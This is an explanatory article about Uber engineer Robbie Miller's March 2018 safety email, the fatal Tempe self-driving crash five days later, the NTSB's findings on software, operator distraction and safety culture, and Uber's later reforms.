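# Robbie Miller's safety warning at Uber's self-driving unit before the 2018 Tempe crash

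## Uber's road tests and the email of 13 March 2018

On Tuesday 13 March 2018, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving unit, sent an 890-word email to the unit's leaders and lawyers. He told them that the test cars kept having accidents, that some of the people supervising the cars lacked proper training, and that the company could take most of the fleet off the road. That Sunday night, one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car.

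Uber set up its self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), in 2015. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, believed the company had to compete with Google to survive, because human drivers could never match the price of a robotaxi, and Uber was starting well behind. Uber hired 40 experts away from Carnegie Mellon University's robotics department and put hundreds of millions of dollars into the work, as Wired reported in *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a federal body that investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot regulate or punish. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes ATG as having over 1,000 staff in five locations by March 2018, with 40 test cars, 254 vehicle operators and 16 supervisors at its Tempe centre. Vehicle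 operators, whom newspapers usually call "safety drivers" or "backup drivers", sat in the driver's seat, watched the road and took over when the car went wrong.

ATG tested on public roads because its engineers wanted data from real traffic to improve its unfinished automated driving system, the sensors and software that drove the car under a person's supervision. Arizona made this easy through an order Governor Doug Ducey signed in August 2015 that let companies test there. When California revoked the registrations of Uber's cars in December 2016 because the company refused to get a testing permit, Uber sent them to Arizona on trailers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, had issued guidance and let companies decide whether to report on their safety practices.

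### From two operators to one

Until autumn 2017, ATG's rules required two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. The other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed what the software was detecting and noted anything odd for the engineers. During September and October, ATG gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel.

ATG told the NTSB that using one operator per car was an operational decision. It said that a new dashboard tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person to manage, and that the change allowed it to run more cars. Some employees heard instead that Uber wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles. Uber denies that cost played any part. The company made the change despite safety concerns that some people had raised, according to a New York Times report that Fortune (2018) summarised.

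Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, told Wired that a lone driver would typically supervise only more mature software, partly because it requires human intervention less often. The passenger had also been a backup in case another safeguard failed. People's attention drifts when they supervise a machine that seldom fails, which psychologists call automation complacency, and a colleague in the next seat helps guard against it. Two operators whom ATG fired for taking photographs at the wheel told Wired they would never have done so with a second person in the car.

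The change came just as ATG was greatly increasing its mileage. Its cars took a year to cover their first million autonomous miles (Transport Topics, *Uber’s Self-Driving Fleet Logs More Than 1 Million Autonomous Miles*) and 100 days to cover the next million (company announcement published by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, *Uber’s AI Self-Driving Cars and Trucks Have Already Driven 2M+ Autonomous Miles*). Former employees remember leaders telling operators to "crush miles". By late 2017 Uber was boasting of 84,000 miles a week.

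### Miller's standing

Miller had previously worked under the engineer Anthony Levandowski at Google's self-driving car project, now Waymo, according to a BBC report republished by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. The report says he then worked at Levandowski's truck start-up, Otto, which Uber bought.

Accounts of his job at Uber differ. The Information, the technology news site that broke the story, called him a manager in the testing-operations group. The BBC and Wired called him an operations manager for self-driving trucks. Fortune (2018) placed him in the unit's testing operations, and two days later another Fortune article (2018) called him head of truck operations. Most of these accounts are consistent if he worked on trucks within the testing-operations group. Packt, a technology publisher that summarised the email at some length, supports that reading. It placed him in the truck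 project, whose safety procedures he thought relatively good, and reported that his complaint was about the cars. Fortune appears to have been mistaken in calling him "head".

This distinction affects how much weight his account deserves. He did not run the car tests, so he was judging a neighbouring programme and may not have known as much as its managers about particular incidents. But he had written up at least one of those incidents himself, and he could compare the car tests with Uber's trucks and with Waymo.

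Miller left Uber for another job on 16 March, three days after sending the email. By the end of the year he was working for Levandowski again, at a new truck start-up called Pronto. Uber had already fired Levandowski, whom Waymo accused of stealing trade secrets. In a 2019 study, Miller argued that self-driving test cars cause more injuries per mile than experienced human drivers. *Uber Whistleblower* (2019), published in The Truth About Cars, questioned how much of the study was a sales pitch for Pronto, which the study praised. That is a fair question about the study, but it has less force against the email, in which Miller privately asked Uber for changes that would have brought a competitor no business.

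### Damaged cars

Miller sent the email to ATG head Eric Meyhofer, software vice-president Jon Thomason, and five other executives and lawyers. His main charge was that "the cars are routinely in accidents resulting in damage", which he blamed on the operators' bad driving or the technology. In passages quoted by road.cc, he wrote, "A car was damaged nearly every other day in February" and "We shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles."

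It is possible to test these against each other. February 2018 had 28 days, so damage every other day means about 14 events. If the cars had one such event per 15,000 miles, they must have driven about 14 × 15,000 = 210,000 miles that month. Uber's public statements point to a higher mileage:

| Basis for the mileage | Miles in 28 days | Events at one per 15,000 miles | Miles per event if there were 14 |
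|---|---|---|---|
| Miller's two figures combined | 210,000 | 14 | 15,000 |
| A million miles in 100 days (Edge AI and Vision Alliance) | 280,000 | about 19 | 20,000 |
| 84,000 miles a week (Wired) | 336,000 | about 22 | 24,000 |

Uber's reported mileage was a third to three-fifths higher than Miller's figures imply. The gap has several possible innocent explanations. The public totals date from late 2017 and may include trucks, and the fleet may have driven less in February. Miller may also have worked out his 15,000 miles over a longer period, or counted "hitting things" and "damaged" differently. For round numbers in an email to colleagues, his figures fit the reported mileage fairly well, and it would be hard to get this close by inventing both. But if Uber kept up that mileage through February, the cars either hit things somewhat less often per mile than he wrote or were damaged more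 often than every other day.

Miller's rate counts a scraped bumper the same as a wrecked car. It does not separate crashes in which the test car hit something from those in which another driver hit it, though "hitting things" suggests that Miller meant the former. It also does not separate the software's driving from that of operators, who sometimes drove the cars manually. Manual driving probably accounts for a large share of the incidents, since ATG's records list only 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, excluding the fatal one. At Miller's rate, ATG would have passed that number in under three months.

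Human drivers offer no easy benchmark either, because people seldom report minor scrapes. One scrape per 15,000 miles might not alarm the owner of a family car, but Miller was writing about cars that employees drove for a living, on routes they knew well, with a computer meant to drive better than a person.

### Takeovers and near misses

Miller wrote that operators had to take control once every one to three miles and that near misses happened as often as every 100 miles. The Verge reported both figures in *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving program just days before fatal collision* (2018).

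The takeover figure looks much worse than Waymo's. 12News, a Phoenix television station, relayed a New York Times report, based on internal Uber documents, that ATG was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, while Waymo's cars went about 5,600 miles between interventions in California. The gap is real, but the ratio is inexact because companies choose which takeovers to count. ATG's own 13-mile target may rest on a narrower count than Miller's one to three miles. A year later, Miller himself called miles per disengagement "a bad metric", because companies define disengagements to suit themselves and because it encourages operators to leave the software in charge when they ought to step in. By that argument, his own takeover figure shows that the software was immature but is weak evidence of how dangerous the tests were.

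Near misses are the better evidence. ATG had for some time kept a separate count of critical interventions, those without which a car would have hurt someone or done more than $5,000 of damage. Early in 2017 the cars averaged between 50 and 196 miles per critical intervention, depending on the week, according to documents described in the International Business Times article *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*. Miller's figure of 100 miles per near miss falls inside that range. If he meant roughly the same thing by a near miss, ATG had made no clear progress in a year on the cars' most dangerous failures, and had meanwhile removed the second person from the car. He may have used a looser definition, in which case the two figures cannot be compared.

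### The people behind the wheel

Miller criticized Uber's management of its drivers as well as its software. "Several of the drivers appear to not have been properly vetted or trained," he wrote, and he complained that repeated infractions for poor driving rarely led to dismissal.

ATG's written standards required operators to be at least 21, with no major traffic violation in the previous three years. Operators trained for at least three weeks in the classroom, on a closed course and on the road, and had to pass a written test and a driving test. The rules classed using a phone at the wheel as a "critical" infraction, which meant dismissal, but ATG fired only nine of the 18 operators it caught doing so between April 2017 and February 2018 and retrained the other nine.

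Miller was complaining about poor driving, not phone use, so this does not confirm his claim, but it does show that ATG treated its most serious category of offence more leniently than its rules required. Barentine had a similar impression of Tempe. It seemed to him that as the mileage grew, managers' regular checks, ride-alongs with operators and improvement plans for weak performers dropped off.

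### Incidents that nobody reviewed

The most specific part of the email describes how ATG responded after an Uber car nearly caused a crash in November 2017. Miller wrote a report and urged the car team to investigate. By his account, he was told that "incidents like that happen all of the time". According to Packt's summary, the team ignored him, but The Verge reported that a proper investigation took two weeks.

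Miller also described a car that "drove on the sidewalk for several meters". *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says* (The Drive) places this in Pittsburgh, and *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme* (Computing) adds that the operator was slow to react. Miller wrote that the incident was "essentially ignored" for days, until he raised it with other managers. He would not have been surprised, he wrote, if Waymo had grounded its whole fleet for weeks over the same behaviour. The BBC counted three incidents in the email and mentioned one in which a car in the next lane avoided a collision only by swerving. This may be the November near miss or a separate event.

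The reply he got in November was callous but probably accurate. At 84,000 miles a week, one near miss per 100 miles comes to about 840 a week, and one takeover every one to three miles comes to between 28,000 and 84,000 a week. No team could have studied all of those carefully, and a team that receives that many soon stops treating any of them as a warning. Miller asked ATG to "work on establishing a culture rooted in safety". Investigators use "safety culture" to mean the shared values, attitudes and habits that shape how an organisation manages safety, and routinely dismissing near misses is a clear example of a bad one.

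### What he asked for

Miller proposed a good deal more than caution. Collected from the various reports, his requests were:

- Put two people back in every car, one to watch the road and one to monitor the software and log its mistakes.
- Train the operators better.
- Cut the fleet drastically. "I suspect an 85% reduction in fleet size wouldn't slow development," he wrote.
- Stop testing after any accident.
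- Review every incident immediately, including minor ones.
- Let anyone on the project, from developers to operators, ground the fleet if they see a safety problem.
- Open the incident database to more of the staff.

The fleet cut is the boldest proposal and makes the others practical. ATG had moved to single operators so that it could run more cars. With 85% fewer cars, each driving as much as before, two-person crews would have needed 30% of the operator hours that the full fleet needed with single operators. Near misses would have dropped from about 840 a week to about 126, which a team might have been able to review. Stopping after every accident would have halted testing five or six times a week at the mileage of late 2017, but less than once a week with the smaller fleet. In Tempe, the cut would have left six of the 40 cars.

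Miller suspected that cutting the fleet by 85% would not slow development, because the cars already collected "more than enough data", but the passages quoted in the press give no calculation for the figure. There is some support for his argument. ATG's cars had driven the route of the fatal crash, one of five around Tempe, about 50,000 times, and a former analyst in Pittsburgh who reviewed incidents told Wired that the sheer number of loops baffled him. A smaller fleet would take longer to meet rare situations, which turn up only over many miles. However, driving the same few streets repeatedly is a poor way to find unfamiliar situations, and the data is useful only if somebody examines it. Miller had stronger grounds for claiming that a smaller fleet "would significantly reduce ATG's likelihood of being involved in an accident", since fewer cars would normally drive fewer miles and have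 fewer chances to crash.

It was also the request ATG's leaders were least likely to welcome. Miller was asking Meyhofer to give up most of the miles its cars drove, and The Information suggested that Meyhofer put too much weight on mileage as a measure of progress.

### How the email became public

The Information published the email nine months later, on Monday 10 December 2018, in an article by Amir Efrati. This was a few days after news that Uber had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, as SiliconANGLE noted in *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). According to Gizmodo, The Information checked the email's assertions with 15 former and five current Uber employees. That many sources provide a solid basis for the general picture, but checking with them was not an audit, and the rates in the email remain Miller's own figures.

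Other outlets repeated the story within days and introduced errors. The Week, in *Uber was warned of driverless car dangers before fatal crash*, dated the 13 March email to February, probably by confusing it with the month of the damage. Packt dated the 18 March crash to 19 March. Gizmodo's Australian edition converted the units inside Miller's quotation, so he appears to complain of hitting things every 24,140 kilometres.

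Miller's email of 13 March was an internal warning to seven people at Uber who had the authority to change the tests or to advise those who did. He did not send it to Arizona's government, NHTSA or the people on the streets where the cars were driving. The Information's headline called him a whistleblower, and the label has stuck, but it fits loosely because people generally use the word for someone who takes a concern to a regulator or the press, usually after the organisation has failed to act. The BBC described the email as leaked but did not name the person who leaked it.

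## The crash and what federal investigators found

At 9:58 pm on Sunday 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe when one of ATG's Volvo XC90s hit her at 39 mph. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, 44, was alone in the car and on her second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. The automated driving system had been in control for about 19 minutes. Streetlights lit the dry road, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further on.

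The NTSB investigated for 20 months. ATG, Volvo and Arizona's transport department were parties to the investigation, and much of the evidence came from ATG. Investigators checked the car's recorded speeds and movements against Volvo's recorders and found that they matched. They relied on ATG's records for its history of earlier crashes.

### The last six seconds

The car scanned the road with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the likely goal of an object with that label. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and started again. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary.

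| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
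| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to pass on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; alert sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never predicted that she would cross the road. Each time the software gave her a new label, it treated her as stationary again. When a label lasted long enough for the software to predict movement, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or bicycle would. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and ATG had not programmed it to predict that pedestrians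 might cross away from a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they routinely met people doing so.

ATG later ran the crash data through its September 2018 software, which kept an object's history when its classification changed and allowed for jaywalking. In the simulation, the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This was the company's own test, but it suggests the sensor data was good enough and the fault lay in how the earlier software used it.

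The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency it held back from braking for one second, which ATG called "action suppression". ATG feared that false alarms would make the cars brake or swerve violently, and it wanted time for the system to check the hazard or for the operator to take over. The system did not alert the operator when that second began. After the second passed, it braked hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely. If a collision was unavoidable, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though harder braking would have softened the impact.

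Removing the one-second delay would not have saved Herzberg by itself. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from her when the software recognised the emergency. If it had started braking at once but still limited how quickly braking could increase, it would have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop from 43 mph in about 21 metres. Immediate full braking might therefore have stopped the car just short of her, or at least made the impact far slower.

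### The brakes ATG had switched off

Volvo had fitted the car with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but both switched off whenever ATG's system was driving. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Volvo and ATG considered their systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not resolve conflicting commands.

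Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle with its systems switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at a steady pace, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, reproduced the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. ATG had a good technical reason for not running both systems at once, but much less excuse for replacing Volvo's braking with a system that was worse at stopping for a pedestrian.

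### The operator and automation complacency

Vasquez was ATG's last safeguard. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue where the crash happened one lap later. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

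Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction near the time of the crash. According to ABC15, a Phoenix television station, her lawyers later argued that police and prosecutors had falsely claimed she was watching the show. Their argument does not change the camera evidence of where she was looking.

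The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. In a police test on the same road at night, an officer driving at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The officer knew what to look for, so the test shows that Herzberg was visible but not how quickly an unsuspecting operator would have reacted. Marc Green, a human-factors specialist writing on Visual Expert, called the police tests misguided and said the police report ignored how much worse people perform when they supervise self-driving cars.

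The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which worsens as a machine fails less often. She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode.

This explanation seems to fit Vasquez's last lap, although it appears to contradict Miller's email. Smart Cities Dive reported that the email described a takeover every one to three miles, which should keep an operator alert. Vasquez's car took about 23.5 minutes to cover one 11.2-mile lap, so it drove roughly nine miles without a takeover in the final 19 minutes. At Miller's rate, it should have needed between three and nine takeovers over that distance.

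One trip cannot disprove a fleet average, and an operator who is looking down will miss some occasions to take over. The route may also have been unusually easy for the software, since ATG's cars had driven it so often. If so, both accounts could be true, because the fleet could have needed frequent interventions while operators on this loop learned to trust the car.

### Probable cause

In its formal determination, the NTSB named one probable cause and several contributing factors:

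- **Probable cause:** Vasquez failed to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her visually throughout the trip.
- **ATG's contribution:** its procedures for assessing safety risks were inadequate, its oversight of operators was ineffective, and it lacked adequate ways to deal with their complacency. The NTSB attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture.
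- **Herzberg's contribution:** she crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired.
- **Arizona's contribution:** its transport department did not sufficiently oversee automated vehicle testing.

The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and it writes more cautiously about Herzberg in its detailed findings. The methamphetamine level in her blood strongly indicated impairment, but the NTSB concluded only that drugs "possibly" affected her perception and judgment. Investigators could not tell whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake. The median had signs prohibiting people from crossing there, though its brickwork looked like a path.

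In *Death By Uber 4*, Green finds it inexplicable that the NTSB recognised the loss of vigilance as inevitable and then named the operator as the probable cause. He also objects to the term "automation complacency" because it places the fault in the person's mind. His criticism has some merit, since the NTSB itself wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation, and ATG's emergency procedure relied on a human to do that.

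The NTSB called Vasquez's 26.5-second glance deliberate, and ATG had prohibited phone use at the wheel. Her inattention and ATG's decisions were both necessary for the crash to happen as it did, and calling one the cause and the others contributing factors is little guide to how much each mattered. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain", according to the safety magazine ISHN.

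### The evidence for a poor safety culture

At the time of the crash, ATG had no safety plan, safety division, or dedicated safety manager. It left the manager's job to its head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report* adds that ATG had a technical team for system safety, but no one whose sole job was to assess the risk of putting the cars and their operators on public roads.

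Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. ATG could not document how often it made spot checks. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash. This is the most damaging finding because it bears directly on Herzberg's death. If Vasquez often spent a third of a trip looking down, a supervisor could have discovered it by watching a few minutes of video. But the NTSB analysed only her final trip, so nobody has established that she did this often.

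ATG's policy also required drug tests before employment, at random, on reasonable suspicion and after accidents, but ATG carried them out inconsistently. The only employees it tested before hiring had started by May 2017. Vasquez, who joined in June, never took a test, even after the crash. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that Uber had never carried out any drug checks, which overstates the failure. The NTSB found no sign that drugs affected Vasquez, so the missing tests did not help cause the crash, but they are evidence that ATG did not enforce its own safety rules.

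Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice-chairman, argued in a concurring statement that ATG's managers had also been complacent, removing the second person from the cars because the cars were performing so well. ATG had attributed the change to its new tablet. Miller told ATG's leaders in his email that the one-person arrangement was not working.

### Miller's claims against the record

The NTSB's findings support Miller most strongly on the second operator. The agency found that removing that person gave the remaining operator more to do and took away a layer of protection. It said the second operator could spot a hazard and remind the driver of her responsibilities. Its findings on oversight also support Miller's broader complaint about how ATG managed its operators.

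The findings give less support to his claim about poor vetting and training. The NTSB found that Vasquez's licence, experience and knowledge of the system were not factors in the crash. She had completed the three-week course and later refresher training, and her driving record met ATG's hiring standards. But Miller wrote about "several" drivers, and the NTSB did not assess the training of all 254 operators in Tempe, so he could have been right about some of her colleagues even if he misjudged what would cause the next serious crash.

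Vasquez's good record at work is weak evidence against Miller's warning. She had no reprimands, but the company seldom looked for violations. ATG rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017 based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which required anyone to check whether she watched the road.

The discipline figures partly support Miller's complaint. ATG dismissed nine of the 18 operators it caught using phones, so dismissal was not rare for that offence. Its written policy was milder on the poor driving Miller complained about. Hitting a kerb led to retraining, and speeding or running a red light might lead to dismissal only if the operator offended again within 90 days. If he was right that bad drivers rarely lost their jobs, the policy was part of the reason, not just weak enforcement.

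His damage figures fit the record least well. They imply about 14 cases of damage in February, while the 37 crashes and incidents in ATG's records average about two a month. In 33 of the 37, another vehicle hit the Uber car, 25 times from behind. In two more, pedestrians vandalised a stopped Uber car. The Uber car hit something in only two cases. It struck a bent post in a bicycle lane in one, and in the other the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

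Uber had announced two million autonomous miles by the end of 2017. Two strikes over that distance is one per million miles, far below Miller's rate of one per 15,000.

One documented explanation for part of the gap is that ATG's list leaves out manual driving, which made up 82 of Vasquez's 234 hours at the wheel. If Miller's numbers and ATG's are both right, a person was driving nearly every time an Uber car hit something, which fits his complaint about the operators.

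The other explanations are guesses. ATG may have left minor scrapes off its list, although the list includes vandalism and so does not seem limited to serious crashes. February may have been an unusually bad month, or Miller may have counted trucks or damage in ATG's own yard. Some of the rear-end crashes may have happened because the software braked when a human driver would not have, but the NTSB does not say so. Whatever the explanation, Miller's damage rate is poor evidence that the software often crashed and better evidence that ATG had trouble with the people driving its cars.

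The NTSB neither confirmed nor contradicted Miller's claim that ATG ignored near misses. Its report does not mention Miller or his email, and neither do Landsberg's statement or the factual reports on operations and automation in the NTSB's public evidence docket. The docket also contains interviews and other documents, so investigators may still have known about the warning. According to Phoenix New Times, Vasquez's lawyers said in a motion that an Uber whistleblower called a Tempe detective shortly after the crash and claimed to have already contacted the NTSB. The motion does not name the caller, and nothing establishes that it was Miller.

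### Whether the email could have prevented the death

ATG's leaders had five days between Miller's email and the crash. They could have carried out some of his remedies in that time, but others would have taken much longer.

Restoring the second operator had the best chance of saving Herzberg while keeping the cars on the road. ATG had put two operators in each car until the previous autumn, and Vasquez had first trained for the second seat. ATG may have had enough operators to do so again. Three of Tempe's ten teams were scheduled to work at the time of the crash, which would be about 76 operators for 40 cars if the teams were equal in size. A colleague in the next seat would probably have discouraged Vasquez from looking at her phone, and might have seen Herzberg and shouted. Herzberg might still have been killed, because the second operator also had to watch a laptop and could not brake.

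Cutting the fleet by 85% would probably have kept this car off the road that night. If ATG had chosen the six Tempe cars to keep at random and left their schedules unchanged, this car would have had an 85% chance of being removed. The cut would not have made the remaining six cars safer.

Stopping the fleet after every accident might also have prevented the crash. At the rate Miller reported for February, two or three cars would have been damaged between his email and the crash. The fleet would still have been off the road on Sunday night only if the stops had lasted long enough.

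Better training could hardly have helped in time. The basic course took three weeks, and Vasquez did not work from 14 to 16 March, so ATG could have reached her only during her Saturday shift or the start of her Sunday one. The NTSB also ruled out her knowledge of the system as a factor in the crash.

Reviewing incidents and opening the database would have taken months to bring benefits. A good review might have exposed the software's trouble with jaywalkers, but the software version that ATG showed could handle the crash scenario dates from September, months after the crash. The NTSB notes that ATG had planned some technical and operational changes before the crash but does not specify them. Restoring Volvo's emergency braking required changes to the radars and to how the car handled competing brake commands, and it was not among the requests in Miller's email that the press reported.

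ATG could therefore have prevented the death, most surely by stopping the tests while it examined Miller's claims. It was able to stop them quickly, as it showed on 19 March, the day after the crash, when it halted road testing at all its sites. But it would have had to act before checking his figures, on the warning of a departing manager from a neighbouring programme. By one account, the company had taken two weeks to investigate the near miss he reported in November.

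## How Uber's leaders and the authorities responded

As far as anyone has reported, none of the seven people Miller wrote to answered him. Computing cited a colleague of Miller's for this, and Futurism's *Whistleblower* reported that the email got no response. Gizmodo reported that the executives did not reply but that Miller's superior told him the team would review the issue. The Verge also mentioned an assurance from his manager.

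All four outlets summarised the same article in The Information, so their accounts probably differ only in what each left out. Most likely, Miller's own manager made him a promise and the top leaders did not respond.

Nobody has reported that ATG changed anything before the crash. The recipients did not reply in the three working days after Miller sent the email, though one of them may have been making enquiries or preparing an answer. But Miller had described a continuing danger to the public, and he would be harder to question about his evidence after he left that Friday.

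### What Uber said about the email

Uber declined to comment on the email when it became public in December 2018. Instead, it issued a general statement that neither disputed nor accepted anything Miller had written. The BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident* carried the statement in full. Uber said its team was "focused on safely and responsibly returning to the road" and that it would resume testing in self-driving mode only after making key safety improvements and getting permission from Pennsylvania's transport department.

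The email became public while Uber was still waiting for permission to resume testing on public roads. Futurism relayed a New York Times report that the cars still sometimes ran red lights and had passed only 82 percent of their track tests. Even so, ATG was testing on public roads again ten days after the email appeared.

According to The Verge, Uber said its safety review after the crash had covered Miller's concerns. Gizmodo attributed the same claim to one unnamed source, and its attribution seems more likely to be correct because Uber would not discuss the email.

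Neither Meyhofer nor Thomason appears to have explained publicly what he did with the warning. A former analyst told Wired that Meyhofer had puffy eyes at staff meetings after the crash, as if he had been crying and not sleeping. Meyhofer and other leaders told employees that the internal investigation would not become a "blame game" and that they would assume nothing about Vasquez. But three days after the crash, Uber's representatives had told police and federal investigators that avoiding Herzberg was Vasquez's job.

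### What ATG changed

A week after ATG halted its tests, Governor Ducey suspended its permission to test in Arizona. In late May Uber laid off its nearly 300 Tempe employees, offering them two months' extra pay in a package that included a non-disclosure agreement. That summer it laid off another 100 operators in Pittsburgh and San Francisco and closed the self-driving truck programme, where Miller had worked. It also delayed the launch of its driverless taxi service from the end of 2018 to 2022.

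Uber resumed autonomous testing on 20 December 2018 on a one-mile loop near ATG's Pittsburgh headquarters. The cars drove at up to 25 mph, down from an earlier limit of 45 mph. A car at 25 mph has less than a third of the kinetic energy it has at 45 mph, so this change alone made a fatal crash much less likely.

Each car again carried two people, whom ATG now called "mission specialists". The second recorded data and acted as a backup observer. A camera monitored the person at the wheel. If they looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Vasquez looked away for 26.5 seconds one lap before the crash, which would have triggered the chime and the report. ATG also cut the maximum time at the wheel from ten hours per shift to four.

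After the crash, ATG kept Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking on. To make this possible, its engineers moved their own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would take priority when both tried to brake. ATG had disabled Volvo's emergency braking because of these two conflicts. The engineers resolved them within nine months of the crash, which suggests that ATG could have done so earlier if it had made the problem a higher priority.

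The new software no longer waited one second before emergency braking, and it braked hard even when it could only soften a collision. ATG also raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, from 5 to 20 m/s³. It told the NTSB that false alarms had not become more frequent, but it was testing only at low speed, so the figures do not show whether the cars would have braked needlessly at 45 mph.

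ATG also created a safety department under a newly hired head with a background in safety management. It moved operational safety and training out of the operations department and made them independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars. It began to build a safety management system, a formal way of managing risk across the organisation, and in May 2019 expected to finish it in four to five years.

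### Concern reporting

After the crash, ATG introduced a procedure called "concern reporting", which let any employee report an issue and request a halt to testing on safety grounds. Before the crash, ATG had encouraged operators to report their own and their peers' rule violations. Such reports might reveal that an operator was using a phone, but the practice was little help to a manager who thought the fleet was too large or that nobody was studying near misses. Miller had raised his concerns with the car team, other managers and finally the executives, and the NTSB describes no procedure that required any of them to respond.

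Miller had wanted staff to be able to ground the fleet themselves. With concern reporting, someone else still made that decision. The NTSB's report does not specify who decided, how soon they had to do so, or whether the cars kept driving in the meantime.

Reporting concerns therefore probably would not have saved Herzberg by itself. Miller had already asked in writing for drastic cuts to testing, and the people he asked had the power to make them. A formal request would have helped if it had gone to someone who had the authority to stop the cars and no stake in how many miles they drove. The new safety department might have filled that role, but the NTSB does not say that it received the reports.

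ATG's changes matched several of Miller's other requests:

| Miller's request | ATG's practice when testing resumed | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Two people in every car | Two mission specialists | Yes |
| Better training | Revised three-week course, annual recertification and at least 30 more hours for existing operators | Yes |
| An 85% smaller fleet | No more tests in Tempe; one-mile loop in Pittsburgh | In effect |
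| Power for anyone to ground the fleet | Any employee could request a halt | Partly |
| Immediate review of every incident | Supervisors reviewed alerts about inattentive drivers | Partly |
| A stop after any accident | The NTSB mentions no such rule | Unclear |
| Wider access to the incident database | The NTSB mentions no such change | Unclear |

The match does not prove that the email prompted the reforms. ATG had carried out an internal review and commissioned an external one, and NTSB investigators told it about problems as they found them. Either review or the investigators could have suggested restoring the second operator.

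The NTSB concluded that Volvo's systems had added a backup layer of protection in case another failed. The Nation Thailand reported that the agency also praised Uber's transparency and its added safety checks. But the NTSB recommended that ATG complete its safety management system, which was still unfinished. A one-mile loop was also an easy test of the new arrangements, because ATG was no longer trying to cover as many miles as it could.

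### Settlements and the decision not to charge Uber

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and her daughter, Christine Wood, ten days after the crash. Wood told Wired that the sum was in the low millions. Months later the company settled with Herzberg's parents and son. Wood also sued the state of Arizona for negligence. The state argued that Uber was partly to blame and was liable for its employee's conduct, and the case was dismissed. The settlements paid the family quickly but removed the most obvious opportunity for a civil court to examine what ATG's leaders had known.

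The Maricopa County Attorney's Office passed the criminal case to neighbouring Yavapai County because it had a conflict of interest, having worked with Uber on a public safety campaign. In a letter of 4 March 2019, Yavapai's county attorney, Sheila Polk, found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office did not explain the decision further.

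Polk's letter leaves it unclear whether she thought the evidence was weak or that Arizona's criminal law did not cover this kind of conduct by a company. She did not mention Miller's email, although it had been public for almost three months and bore directly on what Uber's leaders knew about the risk. She wrote that the collision video probably misrepresented what had happened, and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

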